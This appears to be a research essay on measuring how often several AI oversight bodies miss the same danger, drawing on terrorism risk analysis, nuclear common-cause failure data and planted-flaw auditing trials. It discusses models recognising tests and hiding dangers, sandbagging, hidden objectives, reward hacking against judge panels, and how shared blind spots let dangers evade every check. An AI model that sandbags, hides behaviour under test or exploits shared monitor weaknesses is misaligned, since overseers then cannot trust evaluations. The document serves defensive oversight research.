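Analysts of terrorism argued over the same objection around 2010. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a form of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) based on the formula

risk = probability of attack × probability that an attack succeeds × consequence

In 2010, the risk analyst Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this approach. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that estimating probabilities from current knowledge is not fundamentally different for terrorists than for natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can read risk assessments and respond to them.

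In one hypothetical example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

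Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because an attacker may also do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional assessment predicts plan B and recommends spending everything on protection against it. The table shows the resulting expected deaths.

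| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker picks A if both plans would work. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Here, that option is to protect against both plans, but it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing.

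Records of past attacks can also mislead. In a further invented example, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so the defender prepares for A. But trained attackers had mostly used A, and ordinary attackers had mostly used B. The trained group succeeded in 50% of its A attacks and 91% of its few B attacks, while the ordinary group succeeded in 5% of its A attacks and 10% of its B attacks. Both groups did better with B, so a defence that pushes them from A to B roughly doubles their success rate.

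Records of oversight could mislead in the same way. A benchmark may have missed few dangers because the developers who used it were not trying to hide any.

*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes and rebuts a letter Ezell wrote in response. Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cited Cox's earlier finding that the formula leaves out correlations between its three factors, and that these correlations can reverse its rankings. Multiplying miss rates as if they were independent is the same kind of mistake, because it also leaves out correlations.

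Brown and Cox make the stronger argument about the formula. But their examples show that it can mislead without showing how often it does, and Ezell's doubt about scale also applies to their remedies. Brown and Cox do not reject PRA altogether, since they write that its usefulness "depends on how it is done".

### Adding the actor's choices to the model

A third approach is to model the actor's choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Cox himself, in *Game Theory and Risk Analysis* (2009), calls the two fields "deeply complementary". Hausken (2007), in *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, lets the defender and the attackers adapt to one another. One of the formulas he uses for an attack on a single target is

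probability of success = Tᵐ / (Tᵐ + tᵐ)

where T is the attacker's effort, t is the defender's, and m reflects how strongly the outcome favours whoever invests more.

In oversight, T could be the effort an actor puts into hiding a danger, and t the effort a body puts into finding it. Suppose that m is 1 and that the actor and each of two bodies have one unit of effort. Against a single body, the actor succeeds half the time. If the actor has to divide its effort equally between two dissimilar bodies, its probability of success is one third against each, and one ninth against both if the two contests are independent. But if the bodies share a weakness, one undivided effort may work against both at once, and the probability returns to one half.

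In the last case, someone deliberately causes the common-cause failure. *Special versus general protection and attack of parallel and series components* (Hausken, 2017) analyses the choice between separate efforts against each component and one general effort, and finds that the defender still prefers the redundant system. This weakens a more extreme objection, that measuring correlations is pointless because an intelligent adversary can make unrelated checks fail together. An adversary may well manage that, but it is harder when the checks are different from each other.

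Checkers also choose how much effort to make. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, treats reliability as a public good, which everyone enjoys but each would prefer others to provide. This formalizes Sagan's worry about redundant guards. Makino, Akai and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability*, tested the model on students who paid tokens to maintain one of two machines. In the redundant version, both machines would fail together 1% of the time if each student paid six tokens. But if one student pays six, the other does best by paying nothing, and both machines would then fail together 8% of the time.

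Students achieved higher reliability with less effort in the version of the game that showed them how effort affected their machine. They always played that version second, so practice may explain some of the gain. If the effect is real, telling oversight bodies how much their effort reduces the miss rate might help them use that effort better.

*Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2025) concludes that measures that assume passive failure are insufficient against intelligent adversaries. It calls for models that combine game theory with PRA, but acknowledges that these are still difficult to test against real data. Specifying what the actor wants is a further problem when the actor is an AI. An analyst can make a reasonable guess about a company's interests, but an AI model may have no stable aim to put into the equations.

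### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could lead a model to behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's software made cars do, without anyone having designed it to. In the Irregular incidents, one model wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation, and another carried on after recognising that its targets were real. An analyst therefore needs to know both whether a model recognises its situation and how it behaves, because one does not determine the other.

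Suppose two oversight bodies each miss 20% of dangers independently, so that 4% get past both. The model being tested then starts to recognise 30% of each body's tests, and hides the danger completely whenever it does. If recognising one body's test is independent of recognising the other's, each body's miss rate rises to 44% and the joint miss rate to about 19%. If the model recognises either both tests or neither, the joint rate is about 33%. That falls to about 18% if the model hides the danger in only half of the cases where it recognises the tests, and hides it from both bodies each time.

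How often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test is only partial evidence of whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. It may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway. The count also does not show whether the same model recognises several bodies' tests, which matters more to the joint miss rate than the frequency for any one body. To find out, the bodies would have to compare their results for the same model, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

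### Optimising against a panel of evaluators

Even a process with no aims can select for errors that evaluators share. Developers often use AI judges to score a model's answers, then train the model or select its answers to get high scores. If the judges overrate some bad answers, this process will tend to favour those answers. A panel of judges helps when each makes different mistakes, because the others can mark down an answer that one overrates.

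Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a panel can help. In their simplest model, each judge's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part, c, and an individual part, u. For a panel of J judges,

variance of the panel's average error = variance of c + (variance of u) / J

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. If the variance of c is 0.2 and the variance of u is 0.8, the total variance is 1.0 for one judge, 0.4 for four and 0.208 for a hundred. The limit of 0.2 resembles the floor in the beta-factor model.

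Selection then exploits what is left. If a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the expected amount by which that score exceeds the answer's true quality is at most

√(2 × v × log K)

where v is the variance of the average error and log is the natural logarithm. This leaves out any constant bias, and assumes that very large errors are rare. With four judges in the example, the limit is about 1.4 for ten answers and 2.4 for a thousand. It rises slowly, but it keeps rising. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that learn from earlier scores, on the condition that the judges remain as accurate on the new answers as on the old ones. A search that is finding their weak points may well break that condition.

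The judges' disagreements don't reveal the error they share, because the disagreements depend only on u. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify the shared part from the panel's scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were better. Measuring the shared part requires an outside standard, and errors in that standard will also look like errors the judges share. Two standards with unrelated errors, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge, can correct for this.

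In earlier experiments that Afrin and Shihab cite, panels often reduced the problem, especially when the judges already differed before they were trained as judges. The theory also concerns average scores, whereas a danger counts as detected if even one oversight body raises the alarm. The theory's results therefore do not convert directly into a joint miss rate.

The same selection can happen among oversight bodies without any dishonesty. Suppose the four bodies together miss a danger with probability 0.06, and the developer revises and resubmits the model each time they flag it. If each revision has only a 5% chance of removing the danger, and the bodies' chance of missing it is independent each time, the version that eventually passes will still be dangerous with probability 0.56. If each revision has a 50% chance of removing it, the probability is 0.11. Resubmission does not create this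 risk if the bodies always catch a danger again once they have caught it, but a revision may hide a danger instead of removing it. Anyone reading a clean assessment should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

### What an analyst can still use

Many misses involve no strategy. In Irregular's tests, a fictional company's name led models to a real website by accident, and the warning to Services Australia sat unread in an inbox without anyone planning it. For dangers like these, an average joint miss rate is the right measure, as long as the mix of dangers stays about the same.

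An analyst can include some strategic causes in the model as conditions, such as how a developer chooses a tester. If three testers miss a danger with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, one picked at random has a miss rate of 0.2, but a developer with something to hide would pick the third. The analyst can calculate the joint miss rate for each way of choosing a tester, both when evidence is withheld and when it is not.

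Combining these results into one figure would require the probability that somebody is acting strategically, a kind of number Brown and Cox doubt anyone can estimate. It is easier to work out how large that probability would have to be to change a decision. In the example with five kinds of danger, the joint miss rate reaches 0.10 when strategic actors cause 22% of dangers. Someone who would tolerate a rate of up to 0.10 only has to judge whether the true share is above 22%.

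An analyst can report a worst-case rate alongside the average, but it needs more data and is easy to overestimate. Suppose all five kinds of danger have a true joint miss rate of 0.06, and the analyst estimates each rate from 50 known dangers. The highest of the five estimates would be about 0.10 on average by chance alone, so a worst-case figure needs an uncertainty range.

The dependency matrix, the checklist of coupling factors and the minimal cut sets remain the most useful tools when actors choose where oversight fails, because they identify what could defeat every body without assuming that failures are random. An actor looking for the easiest way past the bodies would want the same list. Preckshot's method for reactors also remains useful, because the analyst assumes that all identical parts fail in the most harmful credible way and then checks what would still work. A single beta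 factor is not a reliable forecast for hidden dangers, because the people or systems hiding them can change it.

Publishing a table of miss rates for each kind of danger would help governments decide where to add a body, but it would also show people trying to evade oversight what they could hide. Brown and Cox point out, however, that credible information about a defender's research and countermeasures can also deter attacks. Oversight bodies could publish the kinds of evidence they compare and share the miss rates only with one another and with regulators.

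## What operating records can and cannot show

Oversight bodies can share their miss rates only after somebody has measured them. Nuclear engineers measure the equivalent rates from operating records, which show what each pump, valve or generator did when a plant tested or needed it. To estimate a joint miss rate the same way, an analyst would need:

- the number of occasions on which a danger was present and the bodies checked for it
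- each body's verdict before it knew the others', since a regulator that repeats a tester's clean result has not made a separate check
- the truth about whether the danger was there
- the cause of each miss
- a common coding rule, so that two people would record the same case in the same way

It is hard to tell from operating records whether a model was dangerous, because a clean verdict may mean only that the oversight body missed the danger. If one body catches a danger, we can see which others missed it, but if they all miss it, their records look the same as those for a safe model until the danger causes harm or someone discovers it later.

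Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many things two searchers both missed from the overlap in what they found. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 dangers exist and that a tester and an institute each find 80. If they work independently, they find 64 in common, and each finds 16 that the other missed. The method then estimates that both missed 16 × 16 / 64 = 4, which is correct. But if some dangers are hard for everyone to find, as in the earlier example with a joint miss rate of 0.11, they find 71 in common and only 9 each alone. The estimate falls to 9 × 9 / 71, or about 1, when both have missed 11. The method assumes independence, so it is least reliable when the bodies tend to miss the same dangers.

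### The US database

The US common-cause database draws on failure reports that plants send to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and on event reports they file with the NRC. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, pool the data at three levels: one type of component in one system, that type across the industry, and all components together. They recommend the most specific level that has enough data.

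The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory now update the estimates every five years, using the latest 15 years of data. The next update, planned for 2026, will cover 2011–2025. Earlier updates moved the starting year forward from 1980 to 1985, then 1991, then 1997, because the early years had far more common-cause events than later ones.

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete failures |
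|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

In a complete failure, every component in the group fails outright, at about the same time and from a clearly shared cause. The decline in such failures is good for safety but makes the estimates worse, and Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method.

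Where data are scarce, analysts rely on a prior, an estimate that they make before looking at the records for the component in question. The current prior comes from the whole industry's experience in 1997–2015. For a pair of components, it puts α₂, the share of failure events that disable both, at 0.0205, and it counts for as much as about 23 failure events. The analyst combines it with new data as follows:

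α₂ = (0.469 + common-cause events) / (22.9 + all failure events)

The prior can easily dominate the result. Only five US reactors have more than one turbine-driven pump in their auxiliary feedwater systems, and from 2006 to 2020 those pumps never failed to start, so their α₂ is just the prior, 0.0205. The original version of the 2020 update mistakenly included reactors with only one such pump, where two cannot fail together. Those reactors contributed about 60 single failures and no double ones, which reduced α₂ to 0.0057. An analyst of AI oversight would make the same mistake by counting models that only one body had checked.

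The prior can also be wrong. Ma, Schroeder and Smith (2018), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, found that the database software was using an older prior than the published reports. For a pair of components, the software's value was 0.0406 and the published value was 0.0257.

### The international exchange

No single country's reactors have enough common-cause failures to show all the ways they can happen, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. Several countries started the exchange in 1994, and nine now take part. Those nine operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*).

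The database holds 2,197 events, 173 of them complete failures, from 209,430 group-years of operation. A group-year is one year of operation for one group of similar components, so the average group has an event about once a century. The group-years matter as much as the events because both are needed to calculate a rate.

A country gets access to other countries' data by contributing its own complete data, however little it has. For example, a country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can see what the others submitted for that period. Each country must formally declare that its data are complete, and a separate operating agent checks that the coding follows common guidelines. The data still differ between countries, because a minor fault may be reportable in one but not in another.

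Pooling also changed what engineers believed about causes. According to Chatri and colleagues, it showed that human actions in design or operation cause more complete failures than manufacturing defects do. But Wishart and colleagues consider the cause coding in the US database too weak to support separate estimates for each cause. Bäckström, He and colleagues, who work for a company that sells risk software, share this view in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (2026).

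The newest part of the exchange, on digital control systems, may be the most relevant to AI. It has ten events from only 59 group-years, five of them complete failures. That is about 16 times the average rate for all components, but the sample is far too small for a reliable rate. The participants plan to draw qualitative lessons from these events.

### Twenty releases without a joint miss

AI oversight has no comparable record, and even a very good one would take years to become informative. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, each with one danger, and the four bodies check them all. The truth about every model later becomes known, and there were no joint misses. If the joint miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.139. The 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is therefore about 14%.

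A clean year would therefore be weak evidence. Bodies with a joint miss rate of 0.06, as in the beta-factor example, would have a clean year 29% of the time. If only half the joint misses had been discovered by the time of the count, the bound would double to 28%. If only one model in ten posed a danger, there would be two relevant cases in the year instead of 20, and the bound would be 78%.

The table shows how long a perfect record would have to last to rule out a given joint miss rate with 95% confidence.

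| Joint miss rate to rule out | Known dangers needed, with no joint miss | Years, if all 20 models carry a danger | Years, if two of the 20 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 49 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.0016 | 1,871 | 94 | 936 |

Models and tests would change many times even in the shorter of these periods, so early results might no longer apply. Nuclear analysts can use 15 years of data because most pumps change slowly.

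A prior would give a more precise answer, but most of the precision would come from the prior itself. Suppose two analysts each give their prior as much weight as a record of 23 dangers, about the same as in the nuclear method. One expects a joint miss rate of 0.06 because the bodies share causes of failure, and the other expects 0.0016 because the bodies seem independent. After 20 dangers without a joint miss, their estimates fall to 0.032 and 0.0009, and the first is still 37.5 times the second. A single joint miss among the 20 would bring the estimates much closer together, to 0.055 and 0.024. Only joint misses can do much to settle this disagreement, and the bodies are less likely to know about them than about any other outcome.

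### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can supply data sooner. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Nuclear analysts already learn mainly from events less severe than complete failures. The international database has 173 complete failures and 267 events in which at least two components, but not the whole group, failed completely. The remaining 80% or so of its events were less severe.

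In oversight, the clearest near miss is a danger that only one of the four bodies catches. Few near misses do not necessarily mean few joint misses, as the earlier examples show.

| Example | Dangers caught by only one body, per 1,000 | Dangers missed by all four, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bodies | 26 | 2 |
| Beta-factor model, with β of 0.3 | 9 | 60 |
| Some dangers hard for everyone | 40 | 82 |

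The beta-factor example has the fewest near misses because its shared cause leaves nobody to catch the danger. An analyst therefore cannot estimate the number of joint misses by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. But each near miss is valuable for finding shared causes, because the truth is known and there are three misses to explain.

### What the law now records

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines four kinds of incident:

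- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

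Only the last can occur without harm. The Irregular incidents and the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified, because nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, and neither clearly involved a model deceiving its developer.

The incident form has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers must also publish a report with each new model. Together, these records contain little of the information needed for an estimate.

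| Item needed | What California's rules provide |
|---|---|
| Occasions on which a danger was present | Only those that became critical incidents |
| Each body's separate verdict | Large developers summarise their own risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved |
| The truth | Known only for reported incidents |
| Cause of each miss | No field for it |
| Common coding rule | Common fields, but the description is free text |

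Staff may be able to supply some of the information missing from operating records. CalMatters (2025) reports that the law protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so such an employee could report a missed danger before it causes harm.

Other jurisdictions will add to these records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. New York's RAISE Act will add reporting duties from January 2027. According to the Mountain View Voice, New York's governor credited California's law as the basis for her state's, so New York's law may have similar gaps. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Audits take place whether or not anything has gone wrong, so they could record some of the cases where a reviewer found no problem, which incident reports leave out. But an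 auditor can confirm that a developer kept its safety commitments without checking whether the model is dangerous.

### Who may see the records

Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list outside testers or foreign institutes as recipients. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals.

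Publishing only totals would protect companies' secrets but would be almost useless for measuring joint misses, because an analyst has to link several bodies' verdicts on the same model. Publishing detailed records without names might not protect companies much, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a record described.

In the nuclear industry, members of the international exchange share detailed records under a legal agreement that protects proprietary data, and they publish their coding guidelines and general findings. In the United States, NRC staff, laboratory staff and members of the industry's institute can use the database. Restricted access makes the coding harder for others to check. Ferrante (2022), in *Development of Good Practices in the Implementation of Common Cause Failure*, complains that the classification of events can lack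 transparency.

The nearest AI counterpart is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrow in scope and the details of its use as unclear. Those categories include dangers that somebody has found, but not records of which checkers missed them. The nuclear exchange gives access only to those who contribute complete records. A similar rule for AI would give each body a reason to submit its misses and clean verdicts too. Contributing complete records would be a big change for many developers. According to the Mountain View Voice, only three of 13 AI companies in a recent study regularly produce incident reports.

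### Asking experts instead

Without records, an analyst can ask specialists for estimates, a practice called expert elicitation. It would be better to ask them, "If the tester missed ten dangers, how many would the institute also miss, and why?" than to ask for the joint miss rate directly. Nobody has experience with joint miss rates.

Experts can share blind spots as well. If the errors of ten specialists had an average correlation of 0.4, similar to that of Kohli's AI judges, they would be worth only about two independent experts under the formula for effective votes. Ten people from the same few laboratories might therefore agree closely and all be wrong.

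Analysts can give more weight to experts who do well on questions with checkable answers, such as how many of one tester's findings another will reproduce next month. But doing well on these questions would not prove that an expert can estimate how often all the oversight bodies miss the same danger. Testing that skill would require dangers known from a source other than the bodies themselves, such as dangers planted for the test.

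## Planting known flaws to measure joint detection

A seeded flaw is a defect planted to see whether a checker finds it. Operating records rarely show whether a danger was present, but the people who planted a flaw know it is there. If several oversight bodies examine the same planted flaws, an analyst can count the joint misses directly.

### How a trial would work

A trial needs organisers who prepare the models, auditors who examine them, and a referee who enforces the rules and scores the results.

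1. The organisers prepare a set of models, some with a planted flaw and some without, and confirm that each flaw really affects the model's behaviour.
2. Each auditor examines every model without knowing which ones have flaws, and has no contact with the other auditors.
3. Each auditor submits a verdict on every model, with evidence, before anyone reveals the answers.
4. The referee records every auditor's result on every model and looks for the cause of each miss.

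The models without flaws are there to reveal false alarms. In an NRC trial of crack detection, 3 of the 22 metal test blocks likewise had no cracks.

The organisers must also choose how much access to give each auditor. Equal access makes it easier to compare the auditors' skill. But a test of how well a real group of bodies protects the public should give each body only the access it normally gets.

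The referee needs the complete record because results for pairs of auditors are not enough. Suppose three auditors, A, B and C, each miss 50 of 100 planted flaws. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Flaws | Missed in the first case by | Missed in the second case by |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 25 | A and C | A only |
| 25 | B and C | B only |
| 25 | Nobody | C only |

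In both cases, every pair of auditors misses 25 flaws together, as many as if the two were independent. But the share of flaws that all three miss is zero in the first case and 25% in the second, compared with 12.5% if the three were fully independent.

The same problem arises with the four bodies in the running example. If each misses 0.2 of dangers and every pair is independent, the fraction of dangers that all four miss could be anywhere from zero to 0.04. The upper end is 25 times the 0.0016 expected under full independence.

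### Three exercises with AI models

Researchers have planted flaws in AI models and asked others to find them. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports an exercise in which four teams investigated one model. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed would earn high marks from the AI models that score answers during training, even when it knew the marks were wrong. The teams had to identify this objective and list the 52 behaviours that resulted from it.

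Three teams succeeded, and on the fastest, one researcher found the crucial evidence in 90 minutes. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed. A small part of that data revealed the objective, and all three successful teams relied on it, so a developer that withheld that part might have caused all four to fail.

Anthropic also compared two techniques that seem very different, one that identifies concepts active inside the model and one that searches the training data by meaning. Both were equally good at finding the revealing documents when given the same general prompt, but only the first led to the cause when the investigation started from one of the model's odd answers. Two auditors using these techniques would therefore be diverse for some purposes but not others.

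The exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the teams knew that something was wrong with the model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

The UK AI Security Institute led an exercise on detecting sandbagging, where a model hides its true abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two games with five models each. The same team of three or four people tried to detect the sandbagging models in both games. In the practice game, it caught one of the two. In the final game, the team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, when it could also retrain the models.

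| Model in the final game | Sandbagging? | Flagged in phase one? | Flagged in phase two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baobab | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maple | No | Yes | No |
| Yew | No | Yes | Yes |

The team judged one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to release. Both sandbagging models were caught in at least one phase, but rejecting every model flagged in either phase would have meant rejecting all five.

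Retraining worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability, but some honest models improved too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, since it works without knowing which models are sandbagging. They also say that ten models and one detecting team are too few to estimate detection rates.

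In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used an AI agent as the auditor and tested it with 13 sets of tools, 16 times per model. The agent had ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

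The results for two of the behaviours show why a weaker auditor can be a better partner. One set of tools included summaries from Petri, a program that puts a model through preset scenarios. The agent did slightly worse overall with Petri, succeeding in 30.9% of runs, but it was better at finding some of the behaviours.

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri as well |
|---|---|---|
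| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Suppose that two agents work separately, that the two behaviours are equally common, and that all models with the same behaviour are equally hard to audit. If the agents were limited to chat, 27% of the flaws would get past both. If one agent also had Petri, only 15% would, even though the average miss rate for these two behaviours is about 40% with or without Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the two behaviours to illustrate the contrast, so the benefit would probably be smaller across all 14 behaviours.

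None of the three exercises reports a joint miss rate. The hidden-objective game had several teams but only one flaw, so its single success rules out only joint miss rates above 95%. The sandbagging game had one team. *AuditBench* reports how often the agent succeeded with each set of tools, but not how many flaws it missed with every set.

### Flawed steel

Nuclear engineers began similar trials in the 1970s to find out whether inspectors could detect cracks in reactor vessels. The Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) was a series of round robins, in which separate teams used ultrasound to search the same pieces of thick steel for flaws the organisers had planted.

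According to Bargmann's *How safe are nuclear pressure vessels in 2001?*, an influential study had relied on experts who expected inspectors to find one-inch cracks more than 95% of the time. In the first round robin, inspectors using the best standard practice had only about a 50% chance of finding a flaw of that size, so their miss rate was about ten times what the experts had assumed. The result was not definitive, partly because some of the planted defects overlapped.

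The second round robin was much larger, with 50 teams from 15 countries inspecting four steel assemblies that contained 120 defects, as Crutzen reports in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*. After the inspections ended in 1984, the organisers cut the assemblies open to check what was inside. Smooth cracks with sharp edges were the hardest to detect, and Crutzen recommends emphasising them in later tests. Some special procedures gave nearly perfect results, but most of them took several weeks to process the data.

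Crutzen also pooled the results of individual techniques to work out how well they would have performed together. Ultrasound beams at 45 and 70 degrees were a good combination because each found defects that the other tended to miss. Adding more beams would have improved performance by only a few per cent and caused inspectors to reject more acceptable steel.

An analyst could do the same for AI auditors. If the analyst recorded whether each auditor found each flaw, they could calculate any group's joint miss rate by counting the flaws that every member missed. Crutzen, however, combines techniques rather than teams and reports average detection rates, which cannot show how many defects a particular group of teams all missed.

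Sullivan and Anderson (2014), in *Evaluation on the Feasibility of Using Ultrasonic Testing*, describe a later analysis of 45 teams and about 429 inspections from the second round robin. Performance varied greatly from team to team, but it did not differ greatly between American teams and others that used similar procedures. The analysis also found that a proposed detection exam would have screened out the weak performers.

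The US industry has run such exams, called performance demonstrations, since 1994. EPRI administers them, and by 2002 the programme had built 20 mock-ups of reactor vessels with more than 300 flaws. An NRC study of the results for fatigue cracks concluded that inspectors should perform very well on cracks at the depth limits in the industry's code.

The exam results may overstate how well inspectors detect cracks, though. The detection curves that Sullivan and Anderson review leave out failed candidates with more than two misses or false alarms. Candidates who failed by less normally passed on a second attempt. An average for qualified AI auditors would have the same bias if it ignored failed attempts. Each candidate also takes the exam alone, so a pass doesn't show whether two qualified inspectors would miss the same crack.

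### How many flaws a trial needs

If a group is tested on 59 planted flaws and has no joint misses, we can be 95% confident that its joint miss rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 flaws. The calculation is the same as for a year of releases without a joint miss. If there are any joint misses, many more flaws are needed to show the same limits.

| Joint misses in the trial | Flaws needed to show a rate below 5% | Flaws needed to show a rate below 1% |
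|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The organisers should fix the number of flaws in advance. Adding flaws after each joint miss until the result looked good enough would make the stated confidence too high. They should also allow for groups failing by chance. A group with a true joint miss rate of 2% would jointly miss at least one of 59 flaws about 70% of the time, and so would usually fail to show that its rate is below 5%.

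The flaws must also differ from one another. *AuditBench* has 56 models, but they share only 14 behaviours. If a group of auditors caught all 56, the upper bound on its joint miss rate would be about 5% if each model counted as a separate flaw, and about 19% if each behaviour did. The 16 runs per model measure how reliably the agent finds a particular flaw, but they add no new flaws.

These trials require a lot of skilled labour. The detecting team in the final sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, four teams that each examined 59 flawed models would need about 11,300 person-hours in total, or a little over six years of work for one person. For 299 models, they would need about 32 years. These figures exclude the time needed to examine models without flaws and to prepare all the models. AI agents could audit many more models at a lower cost,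 but their joint miss rate might not match that of the organisations using them.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody planted

A model may also have flaws that nobody planted, and capture–recapture can give a rough idea of how many. Suppose two auditors examine the same model separately. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 18, with 15 in common. The second auditor has found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the flaws, its 18 imply a total of

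20 × 18 / 15 = 24

The auditors have found 23 different flaws between them, so the method estimates that one remains.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose the model has 30 flaws, six of which neither auditor's methods can detect. The auditors would still find 20 and 18, with 15 in common, and the estimate would still be 24, but they would have missed seven flaws rather than one. The counts would be the same with 36 undetectable flaws instead of six. Variation in difficulty has a similar but milder effect, as in the earlier example with hard dangers. A third auditor with different methods might find some of the six, but the counts would still not reflect any flaws that none of the three could detect.

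Planting known flaws lets organisers estimate how many unplanted flaws exist without assuming that the auditors are independent. Suppose the organisers plant 50 flaws, and the auditors together find 40 of them along with eight that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the auditors have also found 80% of the unplanted flaws, so there are ten in total and two remain undetected. But if the auditors find only 40% of the unplanted flaws, there are 20 in total and 12 remain undetected.

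### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Engineers checked whether artificial cracks resemble real ones by comparing the ultrasound signals from the smooth artificial cracks in the second round robin with those from real fatigue cracks. Crutzen concludes that the artificial cracks were a good basis for a test. AI researchers have few confirmed natural flaws to compare with planted ones, and they disagree about the direction in which planted flaws might bias the results.

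Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models with more diffuse bad behaviour, because their narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internals. Taylor and colleagues suggest that deliberately planted sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, because a model trained to sandbag doesn't have to reason about it in writing. But they think a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals might resist their retraining remedy better than the models they trained to sandbag did.

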